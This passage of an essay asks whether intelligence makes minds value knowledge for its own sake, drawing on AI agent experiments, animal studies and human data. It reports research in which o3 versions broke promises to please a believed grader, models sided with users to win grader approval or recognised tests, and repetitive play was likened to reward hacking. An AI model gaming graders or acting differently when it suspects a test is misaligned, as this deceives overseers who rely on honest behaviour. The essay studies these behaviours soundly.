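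One way to resolve these ambiguities is to make something useless and see whether the agent still seeks it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with a key in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight language model from OpenAI, had to cross a grid to reach a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model picked up the key in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, it picked up the key in 17% of runs.

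The drop shows the model sought the key mostly as a means. The remaining 17% could mean the model likes keys, but it could also be a habit or a mistake, since keys usually matter in games. In a third grid, two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67% of runs, which suggests the key attracted it but doesn't show the model would give anything up for the key.

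To study curiosity, an experimenter could replace the key with a sealed note. In one version, the note would contain the code for the door. In the other, there would be no door, and the model would know the note was useless. The experimenter could then lengthen the detour to see how far the model would go to read the note. Even that would leave some doubt about the motive. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a benchmark in which language models carry out tasks at a computer terminal, also compares matched versions of its tasks and finds that models respond to how useful an action is. It cautions that such comparisons do not cover every possible cause of the behavior, and that a model's written reasoning does not give direct access to its thinking.

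In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested for instrumental value without asking models to act. They had language models choose between pairs of described outcomes and inferred how much each model valued each outcome. They also wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible results, one good and one bad. For example, the first situation might lead to the good result 70% of the time and the second 20%. If a model values the good result at 10 and the bad one at 0, and cares about the starting situations only as means, it should value them at 7 and 2.

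Larger models' values fitted this pattern more closely. The fit was poor when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, so the pattern was not automatic. A version about curiosity could include learning something as a starting situation. If a model valued it at 9 when its consequences justified only 7, the model would be valuing something besides those consequences, perhaps the knowledge itself. But these are stated preferences, and the models gave up nothing to get what they said they preferred.

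### Changing only a belief

Removing a door changes the task, which may affect behavior in other ways. An experimenter could instead leave the task alone and change what the agent believes about it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to study whether a model does what it thinks will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work. A model that follows the grader acts just like one that follows the developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

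The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other read the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. In a late version, the first copy broke its promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. In an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty depended much more on what it thought the grader rewarded than the earlier version's did.

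The documents had to set the two preferences against each other because, in preliminary tests that described only one party's preferences, models assumed that others agreed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law favored a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. The researchers put these claims in training documents because a model that reads them in its instructions may disbelieve them or realize it is being tested.

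The same design could measure curiosity. One copy of a model would read that facts about soil chemistry often help with later tasks and that facts about rock magnetism never do. A second copy would read the reverse. Each could then look up facts on either subject for a small penalty. If each copy favored the subject it had read was useful, the copies would seem to be seeking knowledge for its usefulness.

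That conclusion could still be wrong, because learning that a subject is useful can also make it more interesting. Dubey and colleagues found this in people who read about fruit flies. A model that likes knowledge for its own sake might then seem to seek it only because it is useful. A third copy could read that both subjects are useless. If it believed this and still kept paying to look things up, usefulness could not explain why.

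Neither *Utility Engineering* nor the study by Højmark and colleagues measured curiosity. Højmark and colleagues also did not try to separate ends from means. They count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or to avoid modification. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to change another of the model's beliefs, such as whether approval protects it from modification.

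### Changing the surroundings

A third kind of test keeps the agent's goal fixed and changes the world. If the direct route to the bank no longer passes the library, only the woman who loves books might make a detour. Amin and Singh similarly change the walls of their maze. In one arrangement, the agent goes to $y$ when $y$ is four steps away and $x$ is 11 steps away. If the agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.8 per step and only its reward for staying at a square matters, $y$ must be worth at least $0.8^7$, or 21%, as much as $x$.

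With complete control over the agent's world, an experimenter could do much better. In Amin and Singh's method, the experimenter first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent direct choices between pairs. The agent then chooses between getting some other state for certain and taking a gamble that yields either the best or the worst. If it takes the gamble, the experimenter worsens the odds, and if it declines, the experimenter improves them. Each choice halves the range of possible values for that state, so ten choices place its value within a thousandth of the distance from worst to best.

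Even limited control over the environment helps. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that two suitably different environments are typically enough to identify the reward function of certain idealized agents whose choices include some randomness. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions for identifying the reward function from several agents that share a goal but act in different environments, though it notes that humans do not fit the idealized model. Arghal and colleagues doubt that language models fit the assumptions behind such methods either. A model's goals may also change with its environment. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of task, because a model may reason about graders when it writes code but not when it chats.

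Moving the walls would not reveal a shaping bonus, because the bonus cancels in every environment. But it cancels only if the $\gamma$ in the bonus matches the agent's own discounting. The experimenter could break that match by adding a chance that the run ends after each step, which leaves less time for later steps to cancel the bonus. An agent with a bonus for learning might then start giving up other rewards to learn useless facts.

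### Offering to replace the drive

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind that valued inquiry only as a means would have no reason to give itself a curiosity drive, because it could calculate what information is worth. They compare adding the drive to taking a drug that makes you love opening car doors. The drug wouldn't help you buy groceries, and you might end up opening and closing the door without ever getting in.

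They also think an AI that started with a curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation. Human curiosity is much older than science and often misses what is useful. Students may find the mathematics of lightning duller than stories about Thor, although the mathematics has far more practical value. A good calculation would adjust to changes in what is useful and spend no time on useless puzzle games.

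The argument against adopting a drive is strong for a mind that estimates the value of information well. A mind with poor estimates may have reason to explore more than those estimates justify, as Lattimore's BayesExp does, but it can do so without a new final goal by following a rule and dropping it when it stops helping.

The argument for replacing a drive is weaker, because it depends on whether the mind also values knowledge for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe a machine that wants only titanium cubes and refuses to become a mind that seeks happiness, because there would then be fewer cubes. Bostrom's point that agents have reason to protect their final goals applies equally to a mind that has knowledge as a final goal. If it gave up that goal, it would stop inquiring once inquiry stopped being useful, and would end up knowing less. It might still adopt the calculation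 as a tool, since more efficient practical research would leave more resources for research with no practical use.

Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this possibility. They expect minds to search for information more efficiently "if they don't otherwise prefer doing it in an emotional way", and they accept that language models may end up with some means mixed into their final goals, as humans did. Their argument is a good reason to doubt Land's view that thinking by itself leads any mind to value thought. It is much weaker against Ngo's suggestion that training could make curiosity a final goal, because a mind that acquired the goal in training would have reason to protect it.

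Their argument also suggests a further test, which is to offer an agent the replacement. Suppose the prospector spends $1,000 a year on tests that have no practical use and bring her 2 bits of information. A pill would remove the urge to buy them and leave her just as good at finding useful facts. Her answer should depend on how much she values a bit of information when she thinks it over:

| Value of a bit to her, on reflection | What she would lose each year | Her answer |
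|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | Takes the pill, and would pay up to $1,000 a year for it |
| $200 | $400 | Takes the pill, and would pay up to $600 a year for it |
| $1,000 | $2,000 | Refuses, unless someone pays her at least $1,000 a year |

She buys the same tests today in all three cases. The offer can therefore separate an urge to find out from a considered wish to know, which the other methods can't easily do. Someone who keeps opening gossip sites at midnight and wishes they didn't might gladly take such a pill.

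If the agent doubts that the replacement is as good, it may keep the drive as insurance. People may also refuse because they dislike the idea of altering their minds. With an AI system, the experimenter would have to make the offer real or at least convincing, because a model that recognizes a test may choose the answer it expects the grader to reward. Højmark and colleagues report that one model sided with users because it thought graders would reward that choice.

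## What human and animal curiosity shows about intelligence

Suppose that people do value some knowledge for its own sake. How far this supports the convergence claim depends on how likely it would be if the claim were false. Call the claim $C$. Its rival, $D$, holds that intelligence has no general tendency to make minds want knowledge, and that people are curious because a drive to find things out helped their ancestors, whose minds were limited. If $K$ is the fact that people have some terminal curiosity, Bayes' rule gives

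$$\frac{P(C\mid K)}{P(D\mid K)} \;=\; \frac{P(C)}{P(D)}\times\frac{P(K\mid C)}{P(K\mid D)}$$

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more probable human curiosity is on one view than on the other.

Someone might start by giving $C$ a 30% chance and $D$ a 70% chance, and think human curiosity would be 95% likely if $C$ were true. These numbers and those in the first column of the table are invented.

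| Chance of human curiosity if $D$ is true | Likelihood ratio | Belief in $C$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 30% |
| 85% | 1.12 | 32% |
| 10% | 9.5 | 80% |

In the first row, human curiosity is equally likely on both views, so it doesn't change belief in $C$. It raises that belief a lot only in the last row, where evolution would seldom have made people curious. Replacing the 95% with a higher number makes little difference. Even if $C$ made human curiosity certain, the ratio in the second row would be 1/0.85, or about 1.18, and belief in $C$ would rise only to 34%.

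A selection effect also brings the ratio closer to 1. Creatures that did not value knowledge for its own sake would be less likely to wonder whether all intelligent minds do, so whoever asks the question is probably curious whichever view is true.

### What natural selection would favor

People and animals often cannot tell in advance what a fact will be good for. In *To know or not to know?*, a review of research on animal curiosity, Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024) point out that curiosity leads an animal to learn about its surroundings even when it has no way to work out what the information will be worth. An animal that enjoys exploring for its own sake may already know where to find water when a drought comes, while one that explored only when it could see a use for it might never have found the water hole.

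Natural selection cannot give an animal an estimate of what each fact is worth, but it can favor animals that like finding things out. In people, according to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, curiosity seems to feed into a general sense of desire, and satisfying it into a general sense of pleasure. People also approve of their own curiosity and feel some kinship with a raccoon fiddling with a sealed container. These reactions seem to require additional mental mechanisms.

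Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar account of pain. They say it probably began as a reflex that pulled a limb away from damage, and only later, as brains grew more complex, became a feeling that guides planning. The chess program Stockfish plays better than any human without feeling anything like pain when it loses a piece. In their view, curiosity likewise suited the brains that evolution had to work with. If they are right, human curiosity is roughly what we would expect to see even if $C$ were false.

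A defender of convergence can accept all of this and reply that it is an example of convergence. On this view, inquiry helped our ancestors with nearly everything they did, and over time this useful means became something they wanted for itself. The drive would then be a case of what Ngo expects in trained AI systems, and $D$ would be wrong to treat it as peculiar to evolved animals.

This is a good reply, because it shows that a process which selects only for results can produce terminal curiosity. But the convergence claim says that this *tends* to happen, and one case is weak evidence about a tendency. Let $f$ be the share of all processes that produce intelligent minds which also give those minds terminal curiosity. Suppose we know nothing about $f$, so that every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. The chance that $f$ is above 0.9 is then 10%. After one randomly chosen process turns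 out to have produced terminal curiosity, it is

$$\int_{0.9}^{1} 2f\,df \;=\; 1-0.9^2 \;=\; 19\%$$

The human case proves that $f$ is not zero, but a strong tendency is still unlikely. Even 19% is a high estimate, because the selection effect means the human case was not chosen at random.

Whether a mind comes to like information for its own sake may also depend on how well it could already calculate the value of information. Our ancestors calculated it poorly, so there was no good alternative to the liking. A process that shaped a mind already able to make such calculations might improve them and never produce the liking. We cannot learn from human history which would happen, because people have never had minds of that kind.

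### Animals that pay for early news

Other animals differ widely in intelligence. If greater intelligence brings a greater love of knowledge, as Land's version implies, more intelligent species should give up more for facts they cannot use. The drive account doesn't predict this.

The usual animal experiment resembles the Melbourne lotteries, in which people paid for news that could not help them. The animal chooses between two options, waits a few seconds, and then either gets a reward or doesn't. One option immediately shows a signal that reveals whether a reward is coming, while the other shows a meaningless signal. The animal cannot use the information to change the outcome.

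In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) let two rhesus macaques choose between colored targets by moving their eyes. Whichever target they chose, the monkeys were equally likely to get a large or a small drink of water, but choosing the informative target let them learn the size in advance. After a few days of training, one monkey chose the informative target about 80% of the time and the other almost always.

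The monkeys might have used the information to prepare for the drink, for example by tensing their cheeks to swish the water around. So in a second task, an informative signal always appeared well before the water, and the monkeys chose only whether to get the information immediately as well. They still preferred to. When the experimenters swapped the colors of the targets, the monkeys switched to the newly informative one.

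The researchers also recorded from 47 neurons that appeared to release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward. The neurons that responded to the prospect of more water also responded to the prospect of information, and more strongly in the monkey that wanted it more. This suggests that the brain values both on a common scale, but it does not show that information is a final goal. The same neurons responded to a shape that signaled a large drink, and a thirsty monkey presumably likes that shape only because of the water that follows. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka say that their study does not determine why the monkeys valued the information.

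Tommy Blanchard, Benjamin Hayden and colleagues later measured how much water macaques would give up for information. According to the University of Rochester, where Blanchard and Hayden worked, the monkeys chose the informative gamble even when it offered up to 25% less water. They also wanted the information more when more water was at stake. Neither of the two ideal motives predicts that, because the information is equally useless and contains the same number of bits whatever the stakes. The monkeys may have enjoyed looking forward to a big drink, or they may have habitually attended to whatever mattered most.

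Birds give up far more for information. *Irrational choice and the value of information* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2015) describes experiments by Thomas Zentall and colleagues in which pigeons preferred an informative option that gave food 20% of the time to an uninformative one that gave it 50% of the time. An animal that always makes this choice loses 60% of the food it could have had.

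Vasconcelos and colleagues offered six starlings the same choice, and the birds took the informative option 99.9% of the time. When the experimenters lowered that option's chance of food to 10%, the starlings still preferred it and lost 80% of the available food. At 5% their choices became more erratic, and at zero they switched to the other option. The birds understood the signals, because when they could choose between them directly, they took the one for certain food over one for a 50% chance more than 80% of the time.

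It would be odd to call the bird's preference for the informative option a love of knowledge. When that option gives food 10% of the time, its outcome carries 0.47 bits of information. The other option's outcome carries 1 bit, and the bird learns it only ten seconds later. A patient bird that only wanted to learn outcomes would have chosen the other option, which also gives more food.

### A rule for hunting

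Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the starlings' choice with a model of hunting. A predator spends time $s$ finding prey and time $t$ chasing it, catches it with probability $p$, and then spends time $h$ eating it. If it can't tell whether the prey will escape until the chase is over, its catch per unit of time is

$$R_{\text{no news}}=\frac{p}{s+t+ph}$$

If it learns at the start that the prey will escape, it can give up at once and pay for the chase only when it succeeds:

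$$R_{\text{news}}=\frac{p}{s+pt+ph}$$

The model assumes that an animal choosing between two options in front of it ignores the search time $s$, so the second rate becomes $1/(t+h)$, which doesn't depend on $p$. With a ten-second chase and a negligible time for eating, prey that shows early whether it will escape is worth 0.1 catches per second however often it escapes, while prey that gives no early sign and escapes half the time is worth 0.05. This would explain why the starlings hardly reacted as the informative option got worse. In the laboratory they could not leave early to look for food elsewhere, so they lost most of their food by ignoring the search time.

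The model also predicts that the preference will disappear if the news comes too late to save any time. The preference did disappear when the experimenters gave the news just before the outcome.

But the rule works well in the wild only if prey is easy to find. When search time is counted, prey with early news and a 20% chance of capture is a better choice than prey with no news and a 50% chance only if the search takes less than about 3.3 seconds. The birds' extreme preference therefore still looks like an understandable mistake in many natural settings.

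A simpler explanation is that animals come to like the signal for food and mostly ignore the signal for no food. They would then choose the informative option in order to see the food signal. This explanation fits pigeons, which don't seem to seek out signals that only ever indicate something bad, but it fits rats less well. In *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information*, Ajuwon, Ojeda and colleagues (2022) tested 24 rats. For some of them, the informative lever produced a sound only when no food was coming. According to the 2024 review, rats preferred the informative lever even without a distinct signal for food. But for those rats, silence meant that food was coming, so they may have learned to like the silence.

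Both explanations may be partly right. In *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement*, Daddaoua, Lopes and Gottlieb (2016) found that monkeys searched for signals both to reduce their uncertainty and to see the signals associated with reward.

### Does the preference rise with intelligence?

The table shows roughly how much each species has given up for early news. The human figures come from Bennett and colleagues.

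| Species | Reward given up |
|---|---|
| Starlings and pigeons | Up to 80% |
| Rhesus macaques | Up to 25% |
| People | Sometimes 25% on a single lottery, but 2.9% overall |
| Rats | At least 20% in some experiments, but usually not 60% |
| Goldfish | No preference for the news, even when it was free |

The preference does not simply rise with intelligence, since pigeons gave up a much larger share of the reward than people did. The comparison is rough, because the animals differed in how hungry they were, how long they waited and how much reward the experimenters made them give up. These details can matter a lot. *Human Choice Predicted by Obtained Reinforcers, Not by Reinforcement Predictors* mentions an experiment in which most rats came to prefer the informative but less rewarding lever only once the signals lasted at least 30 seconds. People also vary, and *On the value of advanced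 information about delayed rewards* lists human gamblers among those that choose like the pigeons.

Goldfish offer some support for the convergence claim. In *Do goldfish like to be informed?*, eight fish each made more than 500 choices between an informative and an uninformative side of a tank, and both sides had a 50% chance of food. The fish learned what the signals meant, staying near the feeder when food was coming and swimming away when it wasn't, but they never came to prefer the informative side. The researchers speculate that goldfish may lack the sensitivity to reductions in uncertainty that birds and mammals have. If so, wanting to know might require some minimum level of intelligence, even if it doesn't increase with intelligence beyond that.

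Other explanations are just as plausible. The five-second wait may have been too short to matter to the fish, and eight fish may have been too few to reveal a weak preference. Goldfish are related to carp, which feed mainly by suction and scavenging, so goldfish may have had little use for information about whether prey will escape. Seeking information takes energy, leaves less time for feeding and exposes an animal to predators, so selection may have worked against it where it rarely helped.

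All these experiments concern information about a meal a few seconds away, which is a very narrow kind of knowledge. Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues suggest testing whether animals also seek facts unrelated to food, such as the layout of their habitat or what other individuals are doing. In some older studies that come closer to this, rats learned their way around mazes that contained no reward, and monkeys worked at mechanical puzzles over many days without a reward. But a monkey that solves the same puzzle again learns little from it, so it may just enjoy the activity. These animals also had nothing to give up, so the studies can't show which species would sacrifice most for knowledge.

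### One family of minds

People, macaques, rats, pigeons and starlings may all have inherited their interest in early news from a common ancestor. If the five species were independent cases, the chance that $f$ is above 0.9 would rise from 10% to $1-0.9^6$, or 47%. If they all inherited the same trait, they count as one case and the chance is 19%, the same as with people alone. The chance may lie between these two figures, because the trait could have evolved separately in birds and mammals, and the goldfish results don't establish when it first appeared.

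Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues propose testing whether cuttlefish want information they cannot use. Cuttlefish can remember what they ate, where and when, and can pass up food now to get better food later, so they could probably learn the task. No one had tried it with any invertebrate when the review appeared. The cuttlefish lineage separated from that of the vertebrates about 500 million years ago, so if cuttlefish wanted such information too, the trait would probably have evolved at least twice. Cuttlefish live only about two years, so researchers could also check whether the young, which have most to gain from learning, want the information more than the old do.

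Even that result would come from natural selection acting on animals that cannot accurately calculate the value of information. It would be good evidence that evolution tends to produce curiosity, but much weaker evidence about minds that can calculate that value accurately.

### More intelligent people

Comparing people avoids some of these problems, since researchers can give everyone the same tests. In *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, Stanek and Ones (2023) combined the results of many studies, done between 1925 and 2013, that measured both personality and mental ability. General mental ability is what different kinds of mental test have in common, and fluid ability is skill at solving unfamiliar problems. Need for cognition is the enjoyment of effortful thinking.

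The correlations in the table can range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship, and are corrected for measurement error. The last column converts the first set of correlations into percentages, which are easier to picture, assuming that both traits follow a bell curve. A correlation of 0 would give 50%.

| Trait | Correlation with general ability | Correlation with fluid ability | People of above-average general ability who are also above average on the trait |
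|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in ideas | 0.40 | 0.22 | 63% |
| Need for cognition | 0.28 | 0.23 | 59% |
| Openness to experience | 0.26 | 0.09 | 58% |
| Curiosity | 0.17 | 0.15 | 55% |

More intelligent people tend to be more curious, but the link is weak. Of the four traits, the one that the studies call curiosity has the weakest link with general ability. Its correlation with fluid ability comes from only four samples, totaling 1,171 people, and is so imprecise that the true figure could be zero. The correlation for interest in ideas is also smaller in other work. Clearer Thinking reports that a 2022 meta-analysis by Anglim and colleagues put it at 0.25.

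The true relationships could be somewhat stronger. *The Search for Personality–Intelligence Relations* notes that individual studies often use samples that are far from random. A sample made up mostly of university students, for example, varies less in ability than the general population, which tends to shrink the correlations.

Still, a positive correlation would be likely even if intelligence did not tend to create a love of knowledge. Schooling alone could produce one. Suppose that years of schooling correlated 0.5 with ability and 0.34 with curiosity, and that ability and curiosity were otherwise unrelated. The correlation between them would then be 0.5 × 0.34 = 0.17, the same as in the table. Comparing people with equal schooling would only partly solve the problem, because able and curious people may stay in school longer.

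People also tend to enjoy what they do well, so someone who solves problems easily gets more pleasure from thinking about them. Intelligence would then lead to a liking for inquiry. But that liking would depend on success and might fade on subjects the person found hard, so it may only resemble convergence.

Curiosity can also influence intelligence. *Mind-Personality Relations from Childhood to Early Adulthood* cites a long-term study by Ziegler in which openness promoted the growth of fluid ability between adolescence and early adulthood. Curious people may read more, practice more and end up with higher scores. This would help explain why interest in ideas and openness are more closely related to general ability than to fluid ability, since tests of general ability often reward acquired knowledge.

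More basically, the questionnaires don't separate the two motives. A salesman who studies his customers because it brings in orders might agree that he likes learning new things, and so might a retired teacher who studies beetles for its own sake. More intelligent people can usually do more with what they learn, so purely instrumental curiosity should also rise with intelligence. A correlation near zero would have counted against the convergence claim, so the positive one supports it slightly, with a likelihood ratio not much above 1.

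A better study would measure how much money people of different ability pay for facts they know are useless. It would compare people with similar schooling, use topics none of them is especially good at, and check that they all understand the facts can't help them. Land's version predicts that more intelligent people would pay more. If curiosity mainly makes up for poor estimates of what information is worth, they might well pay less.

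## What the curiosity of AI systems shows

AI systems did not evolve as animals did, so they could be new evidence about whether intelligence tends to produce a love of knowledge. Whether they are depends on how each system came to be curious. There are four common origins:

- Developers reward curiosity by design. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, for instance, researchers train a program whose only reward is how much its observations improve another model's predictions.
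- The system imitates it. Language models learn to predict text that people wrote, and many of those people were curious.
- Developers train it in as a character trait, because they want an assistant that takes an interest in things.
- The system learns it because it serves a task. A system rewarded only for results may do better when it investigates, and so learn to investigate.

Only curiosity that was neither built in nor learned by imitating humans could directly support the convergence claim. If developers build curiosity into a system, we should expect to see it whether or not the claim is true, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A model that learned curiosity from human writing belongs to the same family of cases as humans. A system that came to want knowledge for its own sake from task rewards alone would be a new case. The calculation used for humans and animals would then put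 the chance that more than nine in ten intelligence-producing processes also produce terminal curiosity at $1-0.9^3$, or 27%, up from 19%.

Curiosity that developers put in could still support the claim indirectly, if no training method could produce high intelligence without a built-in reward for curiosity. Nearly every intelligent machine would then have started out curious.

### Curiosity that developers chose

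Anthropic openly tries to make its Claude models curious. Beginning with Claude 3, it added character training meant to give its models traits "like curiosity, open-mindedness, and thoughtfulness". Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behavior the company now intends for Claude, plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes what Claude does. *Listing the virtues from Claude's "Constitution"*, an online catalog of the traits named in that document, includes curiosity among the intellectual virtues. Fortune (2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic says it is uncertain whether Claude has any well-being, but that if Claude experiences something like "curiosity when exploring ideas", this matters to the company.

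Such training might make curiosity a final goal for a model, or it might only teach the model to sound interested. Either way, Claude's apparent curiosity is little evidence of what intelligence produces without such training. If anything, the company's effort is weak evidence that enough curiosity, or the right kind, does not appear by itself.

Elon Musk proposed going much further when he started the AI company xAI in 2023. Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) quotes his plan to make an AI "maximally curious", in the hope that it would be friendly to humanity because people are more interesting than an empty planet. Musk was proposing to choose a machine's final goal, which he would have much less reason to do if he thought that every superintelligence would come to love knowledge anyway.

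Alexander doubts that training could instill the intended goal. Suppose developers reward an AI for every act that looks curious, and it uncovers Mayan cities and sends probes to Neptune's moons. Its goal may be to understand the world, or it may be to know the position of every atom in the solar system, in which case it might later destroy the solar system because an empty one is easier to know completely. Or it may value complexity as information theory measures it, and end up preferring random noise to people. All these goals could earn the same rewards in training.

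The example also shows that the convergence claim leaves a lot open, since two minds could both have knowledge as a final goal and still want very different things. If intelligence drew minds toward one particular kind of curiosity, small errors in training would matter less, because the system would correct them as it grew smarter.

Yudkowsky and Soares see no sign of such a pull. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, another part of their online supplement, they argue that training an AI to seek the truth, as xAI later set out to do, does not make it robustly care about truth. Their example is xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations after xAI instructed it not to shy away from well-substantiated claims that were politically incorrect. The incident shows that xAI could not reliably control Grok, but it is poor evidence about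 what a far more intelligent system would come to want.

### Agents with free time

One way to look for unprompted curiosity is to give an agent no task. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI three times each, for ten cycles per run. The agents could save notes and message a human operator. Szeider told them that they had no external task and could do what they wanted.

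In all 18 runs, the agent found something to do. In seven, it gave itself a project, such as designing a search algorithm based on the behavior of ants. In four, it experimented on itself. One Gemini agent predicted what it would do first in the next cycle and got it wrong. In the other seven, the agent mostly developed philosophical ideas about its own nature. What the agent did depended heavily on the model. All six runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy.

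However, the same instructions described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. Szeider thinks training on human text is the most plausible explanation for what the agents did. Differences in training would also explain the sharp differences between models better than a goal that all intelligent minds come to share. Szeider also notes that no agent asked for greater capabilities. We might expect a mind that wanted intelligence for its own sake to ask for them, although ten cycles is not long.

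In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave newer models much more time. Each agent spent 30 hours without a task, controlling a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The island and the agent's working memory reset every hour, but the agent kept its written notes. Thirteen agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7 in the main experiment, and another five ran on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6.

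The Claude agents climbed hills, built towers and bowled with the rock. Some also ran careful experiments. One agent noticed that things it threw in mid-jump went unusually far. It guessed that they picked up some of its speed, predicted that a throw made while falling would be shorter, and found that it was. Six agents discovered the mid-jump throw, which the island's designers had not known was possible.

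What the agents learned proved useful. The researchers later gave them an hour to put as many objects as they could on the island's highest point. These agents placed an average of 10.3, compared with 3.5 for agents new to the island.

But people had put this curiosity into the agents. In 23 of the 28 long runs, the agent had a file that described it as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring and learning. A program also prompted the agent to continue whenever it stopped, and Anthropic already trains Claude to be curious. The agents had nothing else to do, so they gave up nothing by exploring.

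Much of what the agents did was not a search for knowledge. Cloos and colleagues describe it as play, which seems the better word. One agent spent its last 15 hours arranging mostly the same few objects into stars, crosses and constellations. Another drew figures on the ground in 25 sessions in a row and never went onto a raised platform, though an agent seeking knowledge would have gone to see what was up there.

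More capable models showed more play. An AI judge rated ten hours of activity by Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.7 for four signs of play, such as inventing rules and pretending. Opus scored about five times as high as Haiku on each. We would expect a trend like this if convergence were true, but it also has more ordinary explanations. A more capable model may be better at following an instruction to be curious. The judge also added up the scores of separate episodes, so an agent that did more would tend to score higher.

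### Ignoring a planted answer

Observing agents at work may better show what they investigate without being asked. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions where AI agents would come across them. In Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Verified, two collections of computing and programming tasks, the solution was in a file in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents run errands such as sending messages through simulated apps, a help page listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task".

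The researchers tested GLM-4.7, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that they had trained further. The table gives the range across the three models.

| Tasks | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

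Using the solution would have greatly helped an agent finish its task. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b succeeded 44.5% of the time with no solution planted, and 81.7% of the time when its instructions told it to find the solution file and run it. Reading the file would have taken one command, so even an agent that was curious only as a means to finishing its task had enough reason to look. An agent that loved knowledge for its own sake should have looked too. The agents that ignored the file lacked useful curiosity of either kind, unless they thought that opening it would be cheating.

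Most of the evidence is against that explanation. The researchers had an AI model read what gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 wrote just after seeing a solution that they went on to ignore. It found no case where the agent suspected a trap, and the agent said it preferred its own approach in fewer than 5% of cases. In more than 96% of cases on SWE-Bench Verified, the agent never mentioned the solution. An agent that avoided solutions on principle would have had less reason to avoid a file named README.md, which agents routinely open, but giving the Terminal-Bench file that name made almost no difference. Still, a model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of what affects its choices, and training against cheating might lead it to pass over such files without comment.

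Habit is a better explanation. gpt-oss-120b used the planted solution in 17% of SWE-Bench runs when it had only a command line, but in 11% when it also had a file-editing tool, perhaps because it went straight to editing. More reasoning had the opposite effect, raising the rate on Terminal-Bench from 11% at the model's lowest reasoning setting to 37% at its highest. The rate rose to 53% when the researchers asked the model, as soon as it saw the file, whether anything it had observed might be relevant. The model may have taken the question as a sign that using the file was allowed, but the increase also suggests that it could see the file's value once it considered the file.

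Training can strengthen the habit. The researchers trained one version of Cohere's model on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader range of tasks. With the solution available, the AppWorld version succeeded on 44% of first attempts at AppWorld tasks, compared with 35% for the other version. But it used the planted command in only 3.7% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the other. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents learn from examples in which every result is one they were looking for, so they never learn to notice anything else. Ngo's account predicts the same, since it ties curiosity to the kinds of inquiry that training rewarded. The researchers also tried three ways of training agents to respond to the unexpected, but none increased their use of the solutions.

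### Choosing what to learn

A planted answer is useful, so looking for it can't show whether an AI is curious as a means or as an end. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which learning had little use beyond the game itself. In each of 144 rounds, the player chose one of six potions and guessed its ingredients and their order. The player then took a surprise test on all the recipes.

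The players were 175 people and five models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro were general-purpose models, while the fifth, Centaur, had extra training on data from psychology experiments. Each model played 50 times. The people received nothing extra for learning a recipe.

People tended to learn the recipes one by one and then rehearse them in turn, although the easiest way to keep succeeding was to learn one recipe and keep brewing it. They succeeded in 40% of rounds and scored 64% on the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the game but did worse on the test, because they kept making potions they already knew. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Centaur did worse than people at both. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, scoring almost perfectly on the test and, like many people, going through the potions in regular cycles.

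A model that valued knowledge for its own sake would not keep brewing a potion whose recipe it had already learned. But the game showed after every round whether the potion had worked, and a model trained to complete tasks may have treated brewing a working potion as the goal. Molinaro and colleagues compare the repetition to reward hacking, in which a system collects reward without doing what its designers intended.

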